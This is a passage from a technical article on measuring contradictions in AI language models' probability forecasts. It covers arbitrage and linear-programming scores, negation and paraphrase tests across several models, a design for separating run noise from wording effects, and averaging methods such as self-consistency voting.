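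L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. For an event and its complement, a pencil is enough. With b₁ tickets on a cut and b₂ on no cut, the profit is

b₁(1 − p) − b₂q if the bank cuts,

−b₁p + b₂(1 − q) if it does not.

If b₁ and b₂ both equal b, each line becomes b(1 − p − q), or −bG. The cap allows half a ticket on each event, so the guaranteed profit is |G|/2. At prices of 0.62 and 0.48, the trader sells half a ticket on each event and makes $0.05.

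No other bets guarantee a larger profit. If the true chance of a cut were 0.57, both tickets would be overpriced by $0.05, so a trader limited to one ticket would have an expected profit of at most $0.05. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected one. The probabilities 0.57 and 0.43 are also the coherent pair closest to the model's answers, and each differs from the model's answer by 0.05. For any set of events, L is the smallest number for which the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than L. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof and notes that the result is older.

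Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the score with forecasts of a share's daily return, measured in standard deviations. In one set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The last should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the return is. This profit is the discrepancy of 0.0334 divided by three, because the trader has to split one ticket three ways.

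The table compares the scores for four pairs of answers.

| Event and complement | Gap | Arbitrage score V | Frequentist score v | Linear-programming score L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.48 | +0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 and 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.020 |

The linear program can score any number of connected events at once, though for pairs it is no improvement on the plain gap. It measures only the most profitable contradiction, so a model with one bad contradiction can score the same as a model with many. Adding events can raise L but never lower it, so scores are comparable only between models that answered the same set of questions.

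### How often o1-mini contradicted itself

Paleka and colleagues built an automatic pipeline to apply their two scores to forecasting questions. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 of the questions they generated from news articles. The answer to a question based on an article tends to be yes, because the article reports something that happened. To offset this, they had a model replace key names in some questions while keeping the theme.

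GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, including a negation and a paraphrase of each base question. Each question had a title and detailed resolution rules. Another model call rejected sets that didn't have the intended logical form, for example if the negation's resolution rules didn't reverse those of the original. Paleka and colleagues covered ten kinds of check, including rules for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. For each kind, they ran most forecasters on 200 sets from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. The forecaster answered every question separately.

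A set failed the arbitrage test if V was at least 0.01. A V of 0.01 corresponds to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidential election. This tolerance makes the result more informative than it would be under Filbry and colleagues' rule, which counted any difference as a failure. Answers of 0.60 and 0.65 to two wordings would pass, with a V of 0.003.

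Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed about half the tests:

| Check | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news | Average V, forecasting sites | Average V, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

In the middle of the scale, a score of 0.07 means a gap of about 0.26. The average doesn't describe the typical pair well, though, because a minority of severe contradictions must have raised it considerably. On the forecasting-site questions, the average frequentist score for negation was 0.26. If every pair had had that frequentist score, the average V would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.07.

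The failure rates for negation and paraphrase are so close that the word "not" may have caused few of the failures. Some may also come from the test. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, and Paleka and colleagues remark that getting the resolution rules of a combined question right is not straightforward even for a recent model. The prompt for o1-mini also mistakenly asked for a small probability if the model thought it "unlikely the question resolves NO", when it should have asked for a large one. The sentence before it was correct, so a model could guess the meaning, but the contradiction may still have caused some errors.

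*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reused these checks on Qwen3-8B before and after training it on forecasting questions. The average V fell from 0.030 to 0.020 for paraphrases but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for negation. The frequentist score also fell for paraphrases and rose for negation. Over all ten checks, training reduced violations by 15% on the arbitrage score but only 4% on the frequentist score.

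### Betting against forecasts of share returns

Andrews and Sarkar wanted a set of events whose logical relations were certain, without relying on a model to write the negations. They sampled 100 stock-days, each one share on one date in late 2025, and showed the model the share's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

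The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across 15 models, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A score of 0.199 means that any coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's by about 0.2 or more on at least one event. Rounding to four decimals can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it explains almost none of the profit found. Even GPT-OSS-120B's estimates guaranteed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

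Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for the remaining experiments, partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. They asked for five answers to each question, scored each round separately and averaged the scores. Averaging the answers before scoring reduced the profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five rounds, even at temperature 1. Random variation was therefore not the main cause of the incoherence for this model and these questions.

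Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt reduced the profit. Pairing events with a looser connection, such as two overlapping ranges, increased it, so putting two questions in one prompt did not always help. When all 14 events appeared in one prompt, the profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. Copying can't explain that result, because the 14 events need different probabilities that add up correctly, though it might explain the results from the shared chats of Filbry and colleagues. The model could evidently produce coherent numbers when all the events were in the prompt, but this doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

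Telling the model how many of the 60 returns fell into each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to count the returns itself, start from the proportions and then apply its judgement made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because it applied that judgement to each event separately. Naming the company increased the profit slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot.

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted notes that should make no difference. Most of these increased the profit significantly, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The two notes with the largest effects were an expression of optimism and a statement that the user had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant context could increase the profit about tenfold.

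The gut-feeling note is not a fair test of coherence. "The probability" refers to whichever event the prompt asks about, so the user in effect claims a 70% chance that the share price will fall and a 70% chance that it won't. A model that gave the user's opinion some weight could therefore become incoherent across prompts. For example, if it moved each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.70, answers of 0.60 and 0.40 would become 0.62 and 0.46, which total 1.08. The notes about coffee and the phone battery give a model no such reason to change its answers.

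Questions that link several events were harder. Asking about two shares jointly, as well as separately, raised the profit by 0.0024 on average. Part of that increase could come automatically from adding events, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Profits were still 0.001 higher for two shares, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days, when the joint events in the set added up exactly to one of the single-share events.

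The method also works for events that nobody can check for years. For the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, roughly four times the next-day figure. All these results concern share returns, where the prompt supplies most of the relevant numbers. The models might rank differently on political or legal forecasts.

### Which score to use

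The signed gap is the most useful measure for finding out why a model contradicts itself, because the other scores discard the sign. It also suits the bond-buying software, for which a shift of 0.10 matters only near its threshold of 0.6. The arbitrage score suits rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% may decide whether a risk is worth insuring. It also expresses every result as a profit, so a tester can add up results from different kinds of check. Paleka and colleagues found that models with better consistency scores tend to forecast more accurately, as did Andrews and Sarkar.

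The frequentist score is the natural choice for a pass-or-fail decision, provided the tester replaces the fixed 0.05 with the noise measured in the model under test. For a set of connected events, such as a rate being cut, held or raised at each of several meetings, the linear program finds contradictions that comparing pairs would miss.

A model can score perfectly on all four measures by always being certain. If it gives 1 to an event and 0 to the complement in every run and wording, there is no Dutch book against it, however often it is wrong. Dragonevskiy found signs of this in a model with seven billion parameters, which had almost no measured incoherence but was close to certain on most items. The average distance of the stated probabilities from 0.5 is therefore worth reporting next to any of these scores. If a new version of a model has smaller gaps and much more extreme answers,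 overconfidence may explain the smaller gaps.

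## Telling random variation from a lasting contradiction

The scores in the previous section count a gap in full, whether it would persist over many runs or came from random variation in just two. Suppose a model's answers average 0.5 for an event and 0.5 for its complement over many runs, so that it has no lasting contradiction. If the run noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.10, the sum of one answer to each question has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.10 = 0.14, and about 48% of these sums will differ from 1 by more than 0.1. If the standard deviation of the run noise is 0.04, roughly what Cao and colleagues measured for AuditForecast, about 8% will.

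Testing more questions doesn't solve this. Noise alone produces an average absolute gap of 1.13 times the run noise, which is 0.11 in the first case and 0.045 in the second. Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of that gap but doesn't make it smaller.

Failure rates are therefore hard to interpret. The model o1-mini failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' negation tests, where failing meant a gap of about 0.1 or more for an event near 0.5. Noise of 0.10 between runs, with no lasting contradiction, would cause almost as many failures, but it would give an average arbitrage score of only about 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, and o1-mini averaged 0.07 and 0.08. Noise of about 0.2 could explain both the failure rate and the scores, but only repeated runs would show whether o1-mini's answers varied that much.

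### What a single run leaves open

When a tester sends each wording once, a difference between two answers might come from the wording or from random sampling. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks that a language model scores, notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Such a study counts run noise as something else, usually an effect of the prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation within a single model made up 10% to 34% of the variance, which gives an idea of how much noise could be miscounted. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026) calls its estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound.

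It is better to measure run noise and wording effects separately, but the settings have to match. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured run noise from ten runs of one wording, and wording effects from 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. The wording figure may therefore still include differences between arbitrary reasoning chains that have little to do with the words. It is worth copying the paper's practice of recording noise as undefined when refusals leave fewer than two valid replies, because a zero would make a refusal look like perfect stability.

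The remedy that needs the fewest runs is to run everything twice. Li and colleagues did this with the decision model Jev, adding up the probabilities for a statement and its negation in each run. A lasting contradiction affects both totals equally, so the difference between them is noise. That difference has √2 times the standard deviation of the noise in one total, so they divided its absolute value by √2 and averaged over pairs. This gave the earlier figure of 0.013 for noise alone, compared with Jev's actual gap of 0.064. Because variances add, the two figures should be squared before they are compared, and by that rough measure noise accounts for only about 4% of the gap. Averaging the two runs supports this, since it lowered the gap only to 0.063.

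But a wording effect also stays the same in both runs, so this check can't detect one. Li and colleagues cite another audit of Jev, on sorting texts by topic, in which the negation gap averaged 0.016, no larger than the change from an ordinary paraphrase. The tester has to vary the wording too to find out how much of a gap comes from the negation itself.

### The full design

A full audit asks each question in both directions, words each direction in K ways and runs every wording R times. That takes 2KR calls per question. We can then treat each stated probability as a sum of four parts:

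F = θ + d/2 + u + e for the event,

F = (1 − θ) + d/2 + u + e for the complement.

Here θ is the model's underlying probability for the event, which may be far from the true probability. The second term, d/2, is the bias present whichever direction we ask about. The wording effect u takes a new value for each wording, with variance V_W, and the run noise e takes a new value for each run, with variance V_R. Both have mean zero. Splitting d equally between the two directions is only a convention.

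When we add the two average answers and subtract 1, θ cancels and the two halves of d add up. What remains of the wording effects has a variance of V_W/K in each direction, and what remains of the run noise has V_R/(KR). The expected squared gap is therefore

E[G²] = d² + 2 × [ V_W/K + V_R/(KR) ]

The first term is the persistent incoherence, the part that would remain after averaging over any number of runs and wordings. Suppose the run noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 and the wording effect one of 0.05, so V_R = 0.0064 and V_W = 0.0025. With one call each way and no lasting contradiction, the expected squared gap is 2 × (0.0025 + 0.0064) = 0.0178, a typical gap of 0.13. With three wordings and five runs of each, it is 2 × (0.0025/3 + 0.0064/15) = 0.0025, a typical gap of 0.05. (These are root-mean-square gaps, which are about a quarter larger than average absolute gaps if the noise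 is normal.)

Whether the wording effect counts as noise depends on how people will use the forecaster. For a public chatbot, whose users phrase questions in many ways, averaging over wordings makes sense. The bond-buying software sends the same template every day, so the template's effect is as permanent as d. Its owners should test that exact template and subtract only the run noise.

### Working out the parts

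Suppose we test the rate-cut question with three wordings that ask about a cut and three that ask about no cut, and run each wording five times (the numbers are invented). The wordings for a cut average 0.61, 0.67 and 0.58, and those for no cut average 0.51, 0.45 and 0.48. The overall averages are 0.62 and 0.48, which sum to 1.10, so the gap is +0.10.

To estimate the run noise, we calculate the variance of the five answers to each wording and average these variances over the six wordings. Suppose this gives V_R = 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05.

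The wording effect is calculated from the variance between the wording averages, which is 0.0021 for a cut and 0.0009 for no cut, or 0.0015 on average. Subtracting the leftover run noise, V_R/5 = 0.0005, as in the rewording test, leaves V_W = 0.0010. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns against skipping this subtraction. When there are few runs per wording, it recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the parts together and pulls the noisiest averages towards the overall mean.

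To get the lasting part, we square the gap and subtract what wording and noise would produce without any contradiction:

d² = 0.10² − 2 × (0.0010/3 + 0.0025/15) = 0.0100 − 0.0010 = 0.0090

The lasting gap is therefore about 0.095, nearly all of the observed gap. The standard error of the observed gap is the square root of the amount subtracted, 0.032, so the observed gap is 3.2 standard errors from zero. With only three wordings each way, a gap must be about three standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one barely passes. In an audit of 200 questions, about ten would pass by chance even if none had a lasting gap.

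With the same figures, a quick test using a single call each way would have an expected squared gap of 0.0090 + 2 × (0.0010 + 0.0025) = 0.0160, and the contradiction would contribute only 56% of it.

The formula assumes that the wording effects in the two directions are unrelated, but they may be related. If "lower its target" produces a higher probability of a cut than "cut its rate" does, then "not lower its target" may produce a lower probability of no cut, and the two effects cancel in the total. A phrase such as "How likely is it that..." could instead raise both answers, so its effects would add up. A safer method is to write the wordings in matched pairs, calculate one gap per pair, and divide the variance of those gaps by the number of pairs. The three pairs above have gaps of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.06, with a variance of 0.0012, so the amount to subtract is 0.0004 rather than the formula's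 0.0010. It is smaller because the second wording raised the probability of a cut and lowered the probability of no cut.

Over a whole set of questions, the average of d² measures the size of the lasting contradictions, while the average signed gap shows how much of them comes from a bias shared by all the questions. Subtracting 0.04 from each forecast largely fixes the problem if every pair totals 1.08, but no constant correction will help if the totals vary between 0.92 and 1.08. *Machine individuality* (2026) makes the same split for word ratings. Its statistical model separates a language model's general tendency to rate high or low from its word-specific tendencies, and both from the noise between repetitions.

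### How many questions, wordings and runs

The table compares five ways to allocate 3,000 calls. It assumes the noise from the earlier example (0.08 for runs and 0.05 for wording) and lasting gaps with a standard deviation of 0.08 across questions. All the figures are calculated from the formula.

| Wordings each way | Runs of each | Questions tested | Typical gap from wording and noise | Standard error of the average gap |
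|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.133 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 15 | 100 | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 2 | 375 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 1 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.009 |

Fifteen runs of a single wording are a poor use of calls, because two wordings with two runs each leave slightly less noise in each gap and take 8 calls per question instead of 30. More runs can't reduce the noise for one wording below 0.071, because the wording effect remains. One call each way gives the most precise average lean, but you can't distinguish a particular question's lean from noise. Fifteen wordings with one run each give the most precise gap for a single question, but with this design you can't separate variation between wordings from variation between runs.

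For a general audit, two wordings and two runs on a few hundred questions is a reasonable minimum. A tester who needs to know whether the model contradicts itself on a particular question should use at least three wordings and five runs.

Real noise levels will differ from these, so a small pilot is worth running first. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommends varying everything that will vary in actual use, estimating each variance, and using the estimates in a formula like the one above to predict the error of any larger design. In 1,000 simulations under his standard assumptions, a pilot always identified the change that would help most. A pilot with twenty questions, three positive and three negated wordings of each, and five runs per wording would take 600 calls.

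The table leaves out effects of request phrasing that are shared across questions. If the same few request phrases appear with every question, adding more questions doesn't average these effects out. A phrase that raises every stated probability by 0.03 adds 0.06 to every negation gap, whether there are 100 questions or 10,000. In Messing's formula, the variance from these effects shrinks only as the number of phrasings grows.

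Repeating a question in the same words can miss a contradiction between phrasings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a model that always gives the same score under a given phrasing. Repeated runs give this model a perfect reliability of 1.000, however much its scores would change under another phrasing. In 200 simulations, studies with three phrasings estimated the size of the phrasing effect correctly on average, but each study's estimate was imprecise. Rewordings of the event itself cause less trouble because the tester writes new ones for each question, so their effects are more likely to cancel out.

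A single faulty wording can also dominate the result. Messing found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. He had left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Including that prompt and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, found a similar pattern with languages. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in how positive an automatic classifier rated 12,933 answers about brands, but only 5% when the English answers were left out. Recalculating V_W with each wording left out in turn can show whether one wording has this effect.

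Studies disagree somewhat about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. On MMLU, Messing found that asking every question three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls mostly on new questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation between runs is usually the larger problem and that averaging over runs helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models normally has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

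Messing measured a model's average score, which depends heavily on how hard the sampled questions are. Wang compared two models on the same questions, so the difficulty largely cancelled and run noise made up most of the remaining variation. A negation gap is closer to Wang's case, because the event's probability θ cancels when we add the two answers.

### Resampling whole questions

The thirty answers to one question share the same θ, the same d and any flaw in the question, so they are not thirty independent pieces of evidence about the model. A confidence interval that treats 3,000 answers as independent will be much too narrow.

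The usual remedy is the bootstrap. From a list of 100 questions, the computer draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the answers to each question it draws. It then recalculates the average gap, or the average d², and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Li and colleagues kept the three pairs for each text together, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* resamples whole clusters of related questions. Several questions about the same Federal Reserve meeting should also stay together, since one misreading of the economy would affect all of them.

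Intervals based only on repeated runs of a fixed set of questions show how much the result would change if the tester ran the same questions again, not how much it would change with other questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on computer tasks, and its published intervals reflect only reruns. When Messing reanalysed the ranking, those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

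### Seven current models in three wordings

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used this approach to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions in seven current models. The test was of a different rule from the complement rule, the law of total probability. One invented question was whether a textile plant would close, and the prompt listed reports from several newspapers together with their past accuracy. By exact calculation, one of the papers, the Gazette, has a 0.258 chance of being a careful source. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be

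0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 0.025 in probability.

For 60 items, Potash asked every question in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that..."), which gave three residuals for each comparison. The variance of these three residuals, averaged over all comparisons, is the square of the rewording noise. Squaring the mean of the three residuals and subtracting a third of that variance gives the square of the persistent residual. This is the matched-pair method described above, applied to a different rule.

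The table's last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much of the squared residual in a single wording would be lasting.

| Model | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Lasting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 14% |
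| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 23% |

In every model, most of the squared disagreement was temporary. Gemini and GLM both had an average absolute residual of 0.26, so a test with one wording would have made them look equally incoherent. But as the wording changed, GLM's residuals scattered around zero, while Gemini's scattered around nonzero values. DeepSeek's estimates agreed almost exactly on most items but consistently disagreed on a few.

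The lasting contradictions mostly differed from item to item, so applying the same correction to every item would not remove them. Any overall bias differed between models. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their other answers implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

The residuals were close to zero on most items that stated every number and required only a calculation. They were largest on claims made up of several linked statements, when the prompt described the sources only in words such as "almost always correct". The average residual on those items was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't seem to reduce the residuals. The two models with the smallest average residuals, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Residuals were also no smaller when a model reasoned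 longer under one wording than under another.

Potash checked whether the probabilities of all the possible states, or of an event and its complement, added up to 1. The median error was at most 0.02 for every model, but a minority of the errors could still have been large. The prompts also contained all the relevant evidence, so forecasts about the real world may be less consistent.

Potash sent each wording only once, so the rewording noise includes run noise, and nobody can tell how large each part is. This doesn't bias the persistent residual, but it affects the remedy Potash suggests, which is to average several samples to reduce GLM's incoherence. If the samples all use the same prompt, averaging would reduce only the run noise. The three wordings also changed only the request, not the description of the events, so an effect of how the prompt describes an event would count as lasting.

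The intervals are also wide, because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items. Potash resampled the comparisons individually even though some came from the same item, which may make the intervals slightly too narrow. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate of 0.00 is compatible with a real persistent residual of up to 0.14. Estimates near zero also tend to be too high, because the method replaces negative values with zero before taking the square root. Potash therefore treats a persistent residual as established only when its interval excludes zero, as it does for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

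### What ten runs removed from real forecasts

No published study of real forecasts seems to have used the full design, but one result allows an estimate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested GPT-5.1, with web search, on ForecastBench questions and on complements and other related questions that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote. As a baseline for the paper's own method of reconciling forecasts, it averaged ten independent runs, which reduced the mean squared negation gap from 0.0468 to 0.0112.

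The rest is inference from those two numbers. Let B be the lasting part of the squared gap and N the part due to run noise in a single run each way. Averaging ten independent runs divides N by ten and leaves B unchanged, so

B + N = 0.0468

B + N/10 = 0.0112

Subtracting gives 0.9N = 0.0356, so N is about 0.040 and B is about 0.007. Random variation between runs accounted for about 85% of the squared gap. If it had accounted for the whole squared gap, averaging would have reduced that gap to 0.0047.

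The calculation assumes that the error is squared, so that the variances add, and that the researchers averaged answers to the complements as well as the original questions. The appendix confirms the first assumption by defining the error as (p + q − 1)². The descriptions of the averaging are inconsistent. One passage mentions ten runs for "each original question", but others describe ten runs for every question in a cluster, which includes the complement. The numbers support the second reading. If the researchers had averaged only the original questions, and answers to the original questions and their complements were equally noisy, a fall of 0.0356 would require more noise than the entire original error.

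The implied run noise is about 0.14 per answer, more than three times the average for AuditForecast. It is a root-mean-square figure, so a few questions with widely varying answers could account for much of it. It also includes differences between web searches. But if the ten searches tended to find the same misleading article, averaging would not remove the resulting error, and it would count as lasting.

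The remaining 0.007 includes wording effects as well as the effect of negation, because each question had only one wording. If the wording effects had a standard deviation of 0.05, they would contribute 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, leaving a lasting negation gap of less than 0.05.

Averaging helped much less with sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, reducing the squared error of their totals only from 0.224 to 0.176. By the same calculation, about 24% of the original error was noise and the lasting error was 0.171, so the totals would typically miss 1 by about 0.41 even without noise. The implied run noise is at most 0.13 per answer, close to the figure from the complements, which is some reassurance that the method works.

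One likely reason for the contrast is that bias accumulates faster than noise. If a model overstates each of n outcomes by b, the total is too high by nb, so the squared error from bias grows with n², while the variance of the noise grows only with n. With b = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, bias accounts for 44% of the squared error for two outcomes and 66% for five.

But the two shares also come largely from different questions. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and others from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the study gives both groups equal weight. In single runs, the squared negation error was 0.077 for market questions and 0.016 for data questions. For larger sets of outcomes, the error was 0.120 for market questions and 0.328 for data questions. The 85% therefore mainly describes market questions, and the 24%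 mainly describes data questions. The study reports the ten-run errors only for the two groups combined, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the shares comes from the number of outcomes and how much from the kind of question.

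## Why averaging many samples helps

Averaging ten runs shrank those negation gaps because each run follows only one of the many reasoning chains the model could have written. Researchers first used repeated sampling this way for problems with a definite answer, such as school mathematics. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

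### Voting over reasoning chains

At the time, researchers usually let the model reason at temperature 0 and accepted its final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains of reasoning per problem, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and took the most common final answer. They tested four models, all long since superseded, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training.

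Voting raised the accuracy of the largest model, PaLM-540B, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.7 points on a set of common-sense questions. The smallest model, UL2-20B, rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, so voting could do little for a model that rarely reached the right answer.

To see why voting works, let z be a reasoning chain and a the final answer. The model's total probability of ending with a is a sum over all possible chains:

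m(a) = Σ_z P(z) × P(a | z)

Summing over the chains in this way is called marginalisation. There are far too many chains to calculate the sum directly. But each run picks a chain with probability P(z) and then an answer, so it ends with a with probability m(a). The share of 40 runs that end with a is therefore an estimate of m(a), and the vote selects the answer with the largest share.

Suppose ten different chains of reasoning lead to the answer 18, each with a probability of 0.06, and one chain leads to 26 with a probability of 0.40. The most likely single chain gives 26, but 18 has a total probability of 0.60, so it will usually win a vote among many sampled chains. Wang and colleagues suggest that this favours correct answers because correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. If most chains make the same mistake, the vote will repeat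 it.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tested weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole text. PaLM scored 59.9% on GSM8K with raw probabilities as weights. One likely reason is that sampling already makes probable chains of reasoning appear more often, so the weights count them twice. Long chains also have tiny probabilities even when the reasoning is good. When the researchers adjusted for length, the weights were nearly equal and the score was 74.1%, about the same as for a plain vote. They took the nearly equal weights as a sign of poor calibration, since the model's probabilities barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones.

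### A softer version of the vote

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, turn the vote into a limiting case of a more general method. They raise each answer's total probability to a power α and rescale:

p(a) = m(a)^α / Σ_b m(b)^α

When α = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As α grows, probability concentrates on the best-supported answer, which is the one a vote over unlimited samples would choose. In the example above, when α = 2, the answer 18 has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

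An earlier method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete text (chain and answer together) to a power α. With α = 2, the ten chains ending in 18 have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.40² = 0.16 for the chain ending in 26. The probability of the answer 18 drops from 60% to 18% only because it is spread over several chains.

When α is a whole number K, m(a)^K is the average, over groups of K independent chains, of the product of a's probabilities after each chain. Arzhantsev and colleagues use this to write a single answer from many chains. They sample the chains first, then choose each token of the answer according to how probable it is after all the chains in a group. This helps with programs, where correct solutions rarely match word for word, so a vote cannot count them together. In tests on three Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters, the method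 beat power sampling on mathematics and programming and was up to 38 times faster. On mathematics, it did about as well as a plain vote.

The sharpening step is useful when one answer is right and the rest are wrong, but forecasters should not copy it because it makes a forecast far too confident. If 60% of chains end in "yes" and 40% in "no", raising both shares to the power of 10 and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns 0.60 into 0.98.

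### Three ways to average a forecast

For forecasts, we keep the sum over chains but average the answers instead of taking a vote. If F(z) is the probability the model writes at the end of chain z, the mean over many runs estimates Σ P(z)F(z). In the earlier example, the model answers 0.62 when it begins with inflation, which it does in 60% of runs, and 0.50 when it begins with unemployment. The sum is 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.572, which no single run would produce.

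The share of "yes" answers measures something different from the mean written probability, since a model that always writes 0.62 may also say "yes" every time. The share is also much noisier. If the long-run share is 0.60, the standard error from ten runs is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.155. If written probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, the mean of ten has a standard error of 0.025. Reaching that standard error with yes/no answers would take almost forty times as many runs.

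A tester who can see the token probabilities can also average over the numbers the model might have written at the end of one run. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, weight each candidate number Pᵢ by the probability of its token:

P̂ = Σᵢ e^(wᵢ) Pᵢ / Σᵢ e^(wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the logarithm of the token's probability, so e^(wᵢ) is the probability. If the model has a 50% chance of writing "60", 30% of writing "65" and 20% of writing "70", the weighted average is 63.5. Soru and Marshall report the weighted standard deviation, 3.9 in this example, as the forecast's uncertainty.

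This needs only one run, but it averages over the last token and not over the reasoning that led to it. The variance of the written number has two parts:

Var(F) = E[Var(F | z)] + Var(E[F | z])

Weighting the tokens removes the first term on the right, which is the variation that remains once the chain is fixed. It doesn't change the other term, the variation between chains. In the inflation and unemployment example, all the variation is between chains, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so a run that begins with inflation gives 0.62 whether or not we weight the tokens.

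Soru and Marshall set the temperature as low as the model allowed and report that their probabilities varied by no more than 1% between runs. As in any test near temperature 0, the results may vary so little because the model repeats one chain of reasoning. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. It also searched for news and applied a correction fitted to past outcomes, so this comparison doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

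### Agreement is not calibration

When several people reach the same estimate independently, their agreement is some evidence that it is right, because each may have known something different. But runs of one model share the same parameters and often the same news articles, so they can agree because they all make the same mistake.

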